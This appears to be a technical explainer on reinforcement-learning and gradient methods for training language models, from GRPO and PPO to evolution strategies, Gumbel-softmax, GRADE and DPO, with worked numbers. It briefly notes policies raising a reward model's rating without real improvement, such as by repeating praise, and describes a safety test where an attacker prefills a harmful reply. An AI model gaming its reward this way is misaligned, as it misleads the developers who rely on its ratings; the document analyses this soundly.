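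Suppose β is 1 and training has moved the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The expected rating has risen from 1.4 to 2.3 and the divergence is 0.34, so the objective is 1.96. B's adjusted rating is now 3 − ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 2.15 and A's is 1 − ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 1.92, so choosing B over A now gains much less. The best policy gives the three replies probabilities of about 0.18, 0.79 and 0.03, for an objective of 2.03, compared with 1.80 for always giving B.

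Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial, because training on a reward model without it makes the model's text less coherent.

### Comparing replies to the same request

Sampling several replies to each request gives a baseline without a critic. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average of the other ratings from each rating. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. It became a standard method after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. The table shows the advantages for four replies.

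| Rating | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.33 | 1.61 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| 0 | −1.67 | −1.15 |

RLOO leaves out the reply's own rating because a baseline must not depend on the sampled reply. This matters little in practice, since including it would only multiply every advantage by 3/4 in a group of four. GRPO's division has a larger effect. It gives a group with ratings of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.00 the same advantages as one with ratings of 4, 1, 1 and 1, so a trivial difference counts as much as a large one. A later version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), uses the plain difference from the group average. Belomestny and colleagues explain that Dr. GRPO was meant to correct a bias in GRPO's training and to stop replies from growing artificially longer. REINFORCE++ averages over the whole batch instead of one request, according to *MM-Doc-R1*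 (2026).

If all the replies in a group get the same rating, every advantage is zero and the computing used to generate them is wasted. This happens often with a pass-or-fail verifier. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all eight attempts in a group fail. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* reduces the waste by moving samples to requests whose replies currently get different ratings.

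### How much of PPO do language models need?

Researchers designed PPO for policies that start out nearly random, where a bad update can ruin training. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is a much easier case, because most of the probability at each step is already on a few sensible tokens. In their PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the results. Training also worked best when they relied entirely on the final rating instead of replacing part of it with the critic's predictions.

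They then compared methods on models with about seven billion parameters. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the trained model's reply better than one from the dataset.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four replies per request | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
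| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The gap on the Llama model is probably too large to be explained by the algorithm alone. PPO's dialogue replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so the PPO run may have gone wrong. A judge that gave longer replies higher ratings would also have widened the gap. But RLOO beat PPO on summaries too, and it avoids the work of tuning a critic because it doesn't use one.

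Later work has mostly agreed that the critic is optional. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that RLOO, GRPO and similar methods perform competitively while using much less memory, although it still calls PPO the dominant choice for training agents. He et al. conjecture that PPO could outperform the simpler methods in more uses, because a critic gives each token its own baseline. *MM-Doc-R1* mentions VRPO, a newer method that again uses learned value predictions, to cope with noisy ratings.

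REINFORCE can also make the best reply less likely, even with exact gradients. Suppose three replies have ratings of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The derivative of the expected rating with respect to each reply's raw score is the reply's probability times its advantage. This is 0.027 for the best reply and 0.119 for the second-best, which has a larger derivative because it is more likely. After one step of size 1, the expected rating rises from 0.73 to 0.76, but the best reply's probability drops from 10% to 9.7%.

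Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) that this decline can become extreme. They construct a case in which the original model gives the best reply at least a sixth of the time, yet training makes that reply exponentially rare while the average rating keeps rising. Progress then nearly stops, because such a rare reply contributes very little to the gradient. A KL penalty toward the original model doesn't prevent this, since the penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the best result. Regularly replacing the penalty's reference model with the latest policy helps, because each stage can then have a strong penalty without limiting the total change. The stall is a worst case, and the paper proves the benefit of these resets only for simplified models. Some developers, including DeepSeek, already reset the reference model during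 training.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Training depends on how far apart the ratings are, as well as their order. If the three replies had ratings of 1.01, 1.03 and 1.00 instead of 1, 3 and 0, the ranking would be the same, but the exact gradient would be a hundred times smaller. Multiplying all the ratings by 100 could fix this. Rescaling works less well when the reward model uses most of its range for replies the policy never gives and rates all the likely ones nearly the same.

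Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spread of ratings by reward variance, their variance over replies sampled from the policy. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement, which scales as the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this bound tenfold, however accurate the reward model is.

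An experiment tested the theory by using one strong reward model as the true objective and training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on various substitutes for it. All the ratings were on the same scale. One substitute ranked every pair of replies correctly but left smaller gaps between ratings, so their variance was 0.111. Another ranked only 66% of pairs of the language model's own replies correctly, but its ratings had a variance of 0.630. Training on the less accurate substitute raised the true rating significantly faster. For the first couple of passes through the data, it even worked better than training on the true rating, which had a variance of 0.256.

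Across the reward models, the true improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In a separate test, a public reward model with high variance but low accuracy raised its own ratings most, without a matching gain in the true rating. With longer training, the true rating stopped rising earlier under the less accurate models.

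The right reward model also depends on the policy. A reward model that gives clearly different ratings to one language model's likely replies may give nearly equal ratings to another's. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got worse results when the reward model and the assistant came from different model families. GRPO compensates for a small spread in ratings by dividing by their standard deviation, but this magnifies the reward model's errors by the same factor.

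A reward model's accuracy matters more if a developer generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest rating. Only the ranking of the replies affects which one is kept, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

### Perturbing the parameters

A completely different approach makes random changes to the model's parameters instead of sampling different outputs. It needs no derivatives at all, not even of the policy's probabilities. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which James Spall developed, changes all the parameters at once:

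1. For each parameter i, pick Δ_i to be +1 or −1 at random.
2. Rate the model with parameters θ + cΔ and again with θ − cΔ, where c is a small number.
3. Estimate each derivative as g_i = (rating₊ − rating₋)/(2cΔ_i).
4. Move each parameter by a·g_i, where a is the learning rate.

Two ratings are enough for any number of parameters because each parameter's estimate always includes its own effect, while the effects of the others cancel on average. The table applies SPSA to the raw scores of A, B and C, assuming a very small c and exact measurements of the expected rating. Reversing all three signs gives the same estimates, so four sign patterns cover every case.

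| Signs for A, B, C | Rating difference / 2c | Estimate for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| +, +, − | 0.56 | 0.56, 0.56, −0.56 |
| +, −, + | −0.96 | −0.96, 0.96, −0.96 |
| −, +, + | 0.40 | −0.40, 0.40, 0.40 |
| Average | | −0.20, 0.48, −0.28 |

The estimates again average to the exact gradient. But a single estimate has the same size for every parameter, because the two ratings don't show which changes helped. The variance of one parameter's estimate is the sum of the squares of the other parameters' derivatives, so it grows with the number of parameters that affect the rating.

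Stockfish's developers use SPSA for settings such as how deeply to search unpromising moves. These settings affect which positions the engine examines, so there is no training loss to differentiate. Each iteration plays two games between a copy with θ + cΔ and a copy with θ − cΔ, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*. The update is

θ_i ← θ_i + R c (wins − losses)/Δ_i

where R = a/c². Suppose two settings are at 300 and 50, c is 4, and Δ is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. One copy plays with 304 and 46, the other with 296 and 54. If the first copy wins one game and draws the other, and R is 0.002, the settings move to 300.008 and 49.992. Both c = 4 and R = 0.002 are recommendations for the end of a run from zamar, in *SPSA Tuner for Stockfish Chess Engine*. Earlier steps are larger. Under the usual schedule, c shrinks to about a third of its starting value over 60,000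 iterations.

Such small steps need many games. In *RSPSA*, Kocsis, Szepesvari and Winands (2005) noted that SPSA can be very slow, but considered it viable for game programs, especially where no good alternative exists. According to Stockfish's instructions, tuning many values at once tends to produce random changes, and a value the engine rarely uses may barely change.

In August 2024 a Stockfish developer used SPSA to tune parts of the evaluation network itself (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20240820-1859*, 2024). One run tuned 437 parameters over 54,000 games and another tuned 208 over 112,000, out of tens of millions in the network. The combined changes passed a test of 159,336 longer games with a gain of about 1.3 Elo, even though a script had applied them to an older network than the one the developer had tuned.

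Tuning results also depend on the conditions of the games. In May 2026 the developers adopted values tuned for very long games, after two tests at that length showed a gain. In fast games, the new values lost about 1.5 Elo, with an equally large margin of error, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026).

### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies use the same idea with a larger group of altered models. In each round, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, add random noise ε_n to every parameter of a language model to make 30 variants. Each variant answers the training questions and gets a rating. The method converts these ratings to Z_n by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, as GRPO does for replies, and then updates the original model:

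θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σ Z_n ε_n

Here N is 30 and α is the learning rate. Each variant always picks its most probable token, so the ratings differ only because the parameters differ. The program stores each variant's random seed instead of billions of noise values, and regenerates the noise when it needs it.

The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver uses arithmetic to make a target number from given numbers, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the seven models. GRPO used groups of 30.

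| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies outperformed PPO and GRPO on all seven models with the same settings throughout, even though the researchers tuned the other two methods separately for each model. Earlier projects had used 10,000 or more variants for networks with only millions of parameters, so it was surprising that 30 variants were enough.

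The advantage was smaller in a later comparison. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) trained a newer four-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of four tasks. Evolution strategies scored 78.6% on Countdown, against 74.5% for GRPO, and led by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points on the other tasks. With a third as many rounds, evolution strategies scored 68.1% on chemistry questions, below GRPO's 74.9%.

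The parameters moved about 90 to 100 times as far as they did under GRPO, and nearly all of that movement was random drift. Even a parameter that doesn't affect the rating gets a random push in every round. Hoy and colleagues calculate that the squared distance from drift should be α²dT/N, where d is the number of parameters, T is the number of rounds and N is the number of variants. With α = 0.00075, four billion parameters, 100 rounds and 30 variants, the distance should be about 87, and they measured 87.28.

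The drift is mostly harmless to the task being trained, but it can damage other abilities. After training on the four tasks in turn, the evolution-strategies model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, however, the evolution-strategies model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

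### What each method costs

The noise in a score-function gradient comes from the policy's choices, so it tends to grow with the length of the output. In SPSA and evolution strategies, the noise comes from perturbing the parameters. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 theoretical analysis in which the amount of exploration needed grows with the square of the number of parameters when exploring through parameters, and with the fourth power of the output's length when exploring through actions. By that estimate, a score-function gradient would need 10,000 times as much exploration to learn from a reply ten times as long, and perturbation would need a million times as much to train a model a thousand times as large.

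Neither estimate describes pretrained language models well. A long reply contains many tokens but few real choices, because most next words are nearly certain. A model may have billions of parameters, but those that don't affect the rating add no noise to the estimates for those that do. Hoy and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the model learned the tasks despite enormous irrelevant drift.

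| | Score-function gradient | Perturbing the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives needed | Of the policy's log-probabilities | None |
| Noise grows with | The number of uncertain choices in the output | The number of parameters that affect the rating |
| Memory for seven billion parameters | Usually over 100 gigabytes | About 14 gigabytes |
| Main computing cost | Generating replies, then backpropagation | Generating replies with every variant |

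The larger memory figure, about 16 bytes per parameter, covers the parameters, their gradients and the running averages that the usual optimiser keeps. Perturbation needs only the two bytes per parameter used to run the model, plus a little working space.

Perturbation can also use ratings that depend on more than one output. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains models to judge their own knowledge, so the rating has to compare a model's answer with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Evolution strategies can use such a rating easily because they rate each variant on its whole behaviour and don't have to divide the credit between the two outputs.

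## Can derivatives be passed through a choice of words?

Derivatives can pass through a choice of words only approximately, because the chain rule doesn't apply to sampling. To use a reward model's derivative as well as its rating, some researchers replace the choice with a smooth approximation during training. The most common approximation is the Gumbel-softmax, which two research groups published in 2017.

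### The Gumbel-softmax

We can rewrite sampling so that all of its randomness comes from added noise. For each option i, we draw a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and compute g_i = −ln(−ln u_i), called Gumbel noise. We then add g_i to the logarithm of the option's probability under the policy, π_i, and pick the option with the highest total. This picks option i with probability exactly π_i.

Picking the highest total is still an abrupt choice. The Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a set of shares that add up to 1:

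y_i = e^((ln π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ e^((ln π_j + g_j)/τ), summed over all options j

The temperature τ controls how close the shares are to a real choice. In the example with three replies, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their ratings are 1, 3 and 0. Suppose the noise is 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3. Adding it to the log probabilities gives −0.59, 0.00 and −1.91, so ordinary sampling would pick B. The table shows the soft choice. The last column gives the blend's rating, on the assumption that it equals the average of the three ratings, weighted by the shares. At temperature 1, this is 0.33 × 1 + 0.59 × 3 ≈ 2.09.

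| Temperature | Shares of A, B, C | Derivative of the rating with respect to B's raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.59, 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.09, 0.91, 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.0003 |

The exact derivative of the expected rating is 0.48. At a temperature of 0.05, the estimate is close to zero for most noise values and very large for a few. For example, if the noise left A and B tied, with C far behind, the estimate would be 10. Because the large values are rare, a reliable average takes many samples.

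A high temperature gives steadier estimates, but of the wrong quantity, because training then improves the ratings of blends instead of real replies. If a policy gives one of two words a probability of 0.9, soft choices at temperature 1 give that word an average weight of only 0.82. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of temperature as a trade-off between bias and variance. A common compromise is to start training at a high temperature and lower it gradually.

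### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator uses the real choice to calculate the rating and the soft choice to calculate the derivative. In code, this takes one line:

y_ST = y_hard − sg(y) + y

Here y_hard is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The function sg, short for stop-gradient, returns its input unchanged, but backpropagation treats the result as a constant. The two soft terms cancel when the program computes the rating, so the reward model receives reply B and gives it a 3. During backpropagation only the last term has a derivative, so B's raw score gets the 0.54 from the table. The rating is therefore for real text, but the gradient is for a slightly different calculation.

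The gradient's error depends on how the rating changes between real options. A simpler version uses the policy's own probabilities as the soft choice, without noise. Gourevitch and colleagues note that this version has no bias if the rating is linear, meaning that a blend's rating is the same blend of the individual options' ratings. In the example, it gives B the correct derivative of 0.48, whichever reply the policy samples.

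Now suppose the reward model rates a blend as the square of A's share plus three times the square of B's share. The three real replies still get ratings of 1, 3 and 0, so the correct derivative is still 0.48, but the straight-through estimate averages 0.23.

Gourevitch and colleagues point out that the true gradient depends only on the ratings of real options, while these estimators also depend on how the rating is extended to blends of those options. Many extensions give every real text the same rating but have different slopes. Developers train reward models on comparisons of real texts, so that training does not ensure that the slopes between words are correct.

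### Feeding blended words to a reward model

A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. A soft choice becomes a weighted average of these embeddings. This average is an input to the policy when it chooses the next word and to the reward model when it rates the reply. An equal blend of "safe" and "dangerous" doesn't correspond to any word, and the reward model's training included nothing like it.

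Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, try to limit this problem in diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked text and fill in many positions at once. Their method, EntRGi, gives the reward model a mixture at each position:

(1 − w) × blended embedding + w × embedding of a sampled word

The weight w is the entropy of the position's word probabilities divided by the maximum possible entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when one word is certain. The reward model therefore receives mostly real words when entropy is very high, and a blend already close to a real word when entropy is low. The rule is less protective in between. With a maximum entropy of about 11, a position split evenly between two words has a w of only 0.06, so the reward model still receives an almost pure blend.

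The reward model must also share the policy's vocabulary. If the policy stores "unhelpful" as a single token and the reward model splits it into "un" and "helpful", the reward model has no embedding for "unhelpful" to put in the average. Tejaswi and colleagues set the missing embeddings to zero, so those tokens pass back no derivative. In one of their tests, only 45% of the policy's vocabulary matched the reward model's, but derivative guidance still raised the reward model's average rating for the best of four replies from 1.77 to 2.80.

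Repairs like these don't work for a verifier, which cannot run a program containing a symbol that is 60% plus and 40% minus. The straight-through estimator would give the verifier a real program, but the verifier still couldn't return a derivative.

### GRADE

In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) trained a language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone by backpropagating from a reward model through every generated word. The policy was Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters. The reward model had the same base, so it shared the policy's vocabulary, and Nel trained it to classify the sentiment of 5,000 reviews. Each training run had 250 steps, with 16 continuations of up to 64 tokens per step. Nel then measured the average rating on 25,000 new reviews.

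| Method | Test rating | Gradient variance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE with straight-through estimation | 0.763 | 0.003 | About 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | About 1 hour |
| GRADE with soft choices only | 0.590 | 68.44 | About 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | Not reported | About 1.5 hours |

The straight-through version got the highest rating, and Nel attributes this to its low variance, but the evidence for that explanation is weak. *GRADE* calls 0.003 and 0.050 standard deviations in its text but variances in its results table. A small gradient will also have a small variance, even if its direction is poor, so the two numbers don't show which method had the more accurate gradient.

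The soft version is a bigger problem for the explanation. *GRADE* includes a proposition that the variance of a Gumbel-softmax gradient never exceeds that of REINFORCE, but the soft version's measured variance was over a thousand times that of REINFORCE. The proof sketch assumes that the pathwise gradient has lower variance whenever the rating is smooth. The robot simulations had already shown that a long chain of smooth steps can produce exploding gradients, and Nel reports the same problem, with gradient norms sometimes above 200. The temperature was also high throughout. The schedule would have lowered it from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped at step 250, when it was still 1.82.

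Only the sentiment reward model scored the text. No person or other model checked whether the reviews were fluent or made sense, so a policy could earn a high rating by repeating praise. The straight-through model also moved much further from the original model than the others, reaching a KL divergence of about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a divergence of 10 should have subtracted 1.0 from the objective, more than the whole rating. If the plotted divergence is the one in the training objective, REINFORCE did better on the full objective, scoring about 0.6 against less than −0.2 for the straight-through model.

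The comparison also leaves out RLOO and GRPO, which outperform PPO in many tests. *GRADE* therefore shows that passing a derivative through word choices can quickly raise a reward model's rating, but not that the replies got better.

### Postponing the choice of words

Another approach is to use a language model that makes no word choices until the end. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, trained a model called ELF, which generates text much as a diffusion model generates a picture. It starts with random numbers in place of the embeddings and refines them all together over 64 steps, each of which has a derivative. It converts them into words only after the last step.

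The remaining obstacles are the conversion and the verifier. Han and colleagues bridge both with a critic that looks at partly refined embeddings and predicts the probability that the finished answer will pass. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy to a step near the middle of generation, without keeping the information needed for derivatives.
2. Run one more step and keep that information.
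3. Have the critic predict success, and backpropagate from its prediction through that step to the policy's parameters.
4. Generate complete answers with the new policy, check them with the verifier, and use the results to update the critic.

The last step matters because training fails if the critic doesn't keep up with the policy. The method is a form of the stochastic value gradients described earlier, with embeddings in place of a robot's torques.

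Their best critic makes a separate prediction at each word position and combines them. The predictions all learn from the same pass-or-fail result, but each position gets a more direct derivative. On Game24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, this critic reached 58.2%, against 51.2% for one that first averaged the positions together. When the researchers swapped the two critics partway through training, each policy ended near the level of the critic it had been given.

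The table compares the better critic with score-function training on four kinds of puzzle. The figures are percentages of correct answers. In Knights and Knaves, the solver works out which characters are lying. GPT-2 is an older model of similar size that writes one word at a time.

| Model and training | Countdown | Sudoku | Knights and Knaves | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF, imitation only | 42.8 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 |
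| ELF, then score-function gradient | 42.6 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 47.4 |
| ELF, then pathwise gradient | 49.7 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-2, imitation only | 45.1 | 0.8 | 92.7 | 28.0 |
| GPT-2, then score-function gradient | 60.9 | 0.8 | 92.8 | 46.7 |

On Game24, ELF gained 14.2 points with the pathwise gradient and 3.4 with the score-function gradient. But GPT-2 gained 18.7 points on the same puzzle with ordinary score-function training, although it started and finished lower. The pathwise gradient was clearly better for ELF, but these results don't show that it is better for language models in general.

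To find out why, the researchers tested whether the gradient estimates agreed before any of this training. They generated up to 2,048 Game24 answers, computed one gradient from each, and randomly split the gradients into two halves. They then averaged each half and measured the angle between the averages. The two averages should point in increasingly similar directions as the number of answers grows if the estimates contain a real signal, but should be unrelated if the estimates are mostly noise.

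The pathwise averages agreed from 256 answers on. ELF's score-function averages agreed no better than a control whose true average was zero, even with all 2,048 answers, while GPT-2's did better than the control at 1,024. This is probably because GPT-2 makes one random choice per word, whereas ELF adds noise to every number in every embedding at each step, so credit for a single pass or fail has to be divided among a huge number of random values.

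Two halves can also agree because they share a mistake, and here both used the same critic. To check for this, the researchers took one large step along each average gradient and measured accuracy with the real verifier. The pathwise step raised accuracy by about 4 points, while the score-function step and a step in a random direction each changed it by no more than about 1 point.

The advantage held in a larger version of ELF but was smaller on Game24, where the pathwise gradient gained 12.4 points and the score-function gradient 8.3. Even the larger version has only 652 million parameters. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four synthetic puzzles with exact verifiers, not natural-language tasks or learned ratings. The gains also depended on generating answers the same way as in training. With a 16-step procedure that takes less compute, the trained model solved 24.3% of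 Countdown problems, hardly more than the 23.8% it solved before. A further round of training to imitate its own verified answers raised this to 45.6%.

### Using a judge's derivative to share out credit

A judge's derivatives can help assign credit to individual words even if the policy isn't trained by backpropagating through the judge. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask a judge model whether a reply meets each item in a rubric, and the judge answers true or false. The method estimates each word's contribution to the verdict by taking the dot product of the word's embedding and the derivative of the verdict's log-probability with respect to that embedding. A softmax then turns these estimates into each word's share of the reply's rating.

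The policy then trains with GRPO, using a separate advantage for each word. Each word gets credit for its own share and the shares of all later words. If a four-word reply has a rating of 1 and shares of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, its words get 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. This makes sense in that an early word can affect what follows, but the last words always get little credit. They can even get a negative advantage in a good reply, because the baseline is an average over all positions.

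Grad2Reward still beat ordinary GRPO in all 24 comparisons across three models, four datasets and two graders. On HealthBench, the set of health conversations, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 after GRPO and 44.5 after Grad2Reward. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the scores were 45.5, 47.8 and 51.1. On two medical datasets, Grad2Reward matched GRPO's performance in a little over half as many training steps.

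These results are more convincing than a rise in the training rating alone, because the judge in training was a frozen copy of the original policy, while the graders were larger, separate models. The graders also used rubrics, though, so they would share any weakness in the rubrics. Unlike *GRADE*, Grad2Reward doesn't need a correct derivative to train the policy. If the shares are poor, credit goes to the wrong words, but the reply's total rating stays the same.

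### Steering a reply while the model writes it

Derivatives can also improve a single reply without changing the model's parameters. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the raw scores of the words in a draft, using derivatives from a reward model and from the language model's own likelihood. The likelihood keeps the draft close to text the model would normally write. The paper reports an accuracy gain of over 20% on a hard mathematics benchmark, with about 10–40% fewer model calls than strong alternatives.

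In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) intervene only where the language model is unsure of the next word, because earlier work found that errors tend to occur there. At such a point, their method uses the reward model's derivative to choose a word, inserts it, and lets the language model continue to the next uncertain point. It repeats this a few times and keeps the continuation with the highest rating.

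On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, the method raised an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.1% to 54.0%. A version without the derivative, which sampled several continuations from the model and kept the best, reached 52.9%, so 8.8 of the 9.9 points gained came from choosing among continuations.

The derivative made a larger difference in a safety test in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful reply and the model continues it. The attack succeeded 54% of the time against the original model, 38% with selection alone, and 26% with both selection and the derivative. Selection can only work if the model sometimes writes a good continuation by itself. It may rarely do so after a harmful opening, and an inserted word can then redirect the reply.

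Developers can also train a model on steered replies. Tejaswi and colleagues generate replies with derivative guidance, then train the model to make them more likely, as in imitation. For the same number of training steps, this raised the reward model's rating by up to 0.90 more than a version of GRPO did. It was faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings, because backpropagating through the reward model adds computation.

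### Does ordinary training already carry this signal?

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that PPO and GRPO approximate a value gradient, even without a critic. This gradient is the derivative of the expected final rating with respect to the model's internal state at a particular word. Computing it exactly would require differentiating through every later word choice.

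Their argument relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses its internal states at earlier words when predicting a later one. Attention has a derivative, so when GRPO makes a later word more likely, backpropagation also adjusts how the model processes the earlier words that contributed to it. Backpropagation misses only the path in which an earlier state changes which word the model picks, and that word changes everything after it.

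Asadulaev and colleagues derive a limit on the missing part at each word, proportional to √(H/ln V), where H is the entropy of the choice and V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the square root is about 0.07 when one word has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, and about 0.25 when two words have 50% each. Most words in a reply are nearly certain, so the missing part should usually be small.

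But the limit is loosest where the model is uncertain which word to choose, and those choices may decide whether the reply is good. Lin and Zhang intervened at uncertain words for this reason. The signal that travels through attention also comes from the advantage, which in GRPO is a single number for the whole reply. That number contains no information about how the rating would change if a particular word were different. A reward model's derivative is meant to provide that information.

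The argument also includes a proof that score-function and pathwise gradients are equal on average when the policy makes a continuous choice with added noise. However, one may need far more samples than the other to be useful. ELF's refinement steps are choices of this kind, and its score-function gradient was still indistinguishable from noise after 2,048 answers. GPT-2's results are more favorable to the hypothesis, since ordinary training gave it large gains on two of the four puzzles.

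Under the hypothesis, training should help most when a model has a strong value gradient and still has room to improve. The researchers tested this in a setup they call "partially toy-like". They used 20 checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, saved at different stages of its original training, and the task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. The predicted gains had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains. Part of this correlation could reflect the room for improvement, which is a factor in the prediction. Because the answer is a single label, the test also provides little evidence about passing credit through a long series of word choices.

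SofT-GRPO doesn't differentiate the rating, although they also cite it as a case where direct backpropagation improved on ordinary training. In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) have a model reason in blended words with added Gumbel noise, then write its answer in real words. A score-function gradient makes the noisy values behind correct answers more likely. This beat ordinary GRPO by only 0.13 percentage points when the model had one attempt per problem, and by 2.19 points when it had 32.

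### What large-scale training uses

Published large-scale training still relies on score-function gradients. Han and colleagues say methods like PPO and GRPO are behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Zheng and colleagues call training with verifiers a standard way to improve step-by-step reasoning, and they consider GRPO the most representative method of this kind.

A score-function gradient works with any rating, which is the main practical reason to use it. Nel recommends PPO over GRADE when the rating requires real text or comes from a model with a different vocabulary. At least one of these conditions applies to every verifier and to most judges from another model family, which developers may use to avoid self-preference. Pathwise training must also backpropagate through the reward model and the whole series of generated words, which is partly why GRADE took twice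 as long as REINFORCE for the same number of steps. Pathwise training might still take less time overall if its lower noise saved enough steps, but the experiments with GRADE and ELF used models of four billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the assistants companies deploy.

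## Can comparisons train the model without a separate rating?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains an assistant on people's comparisons without a reward model and without sampling new replies during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss from the usual objective, a high expected rating with a KL penalty. The loss needs only stored pairs of replies, so ordinary gradient descent can lower it.

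### The best policy under a KL penalty

The objective is E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). For a given request, the policy that maximises it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

In other words, we multiply each reply's original probability by the exponential of its rating divided by β, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the rating gives

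r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

If we substitute this for the rating, the objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

In the example with three replies, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their ratings are 1, 3 and 0. With β = 1, the products are 0.5e ≈ 1.36, 0.3e³ ≈ 6.03 and 0.2, and their sum, Z, is about 7.59. Dividing each product by Z gives the best probabilities stated earlier, 0.18, 0.79 and 0.03. For real replies, nobody can calculate Z, because the sum has a term for every possible reply.

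### Removing the reward model

The unknown Z is the same for every reply to a request, and the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two ratings. When we put the formula for the rating into that loss, β ln Z cancels. Replacing π* with the policy we are training gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

Here w is the preferred reply and l is the rejected one. The quantity β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the policy's implicit rating of a reply y. It is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if less likely.

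Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred reply's log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected reply's has fallen by 1. The implicit ratings are 0.2 and −0.1, so the predicted probability of this preference is σ(0.3) ≈ 57% and the loss is 0.55. The table compares this with other changes.

| Change in log-probability, preferred reply | Change, rejected reply | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
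| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| +2 | −1 | 57% | 0.55 |
| −1 | −4 | 57% | 0.55 |
| −2 | +1 | 43% | 0.85 |

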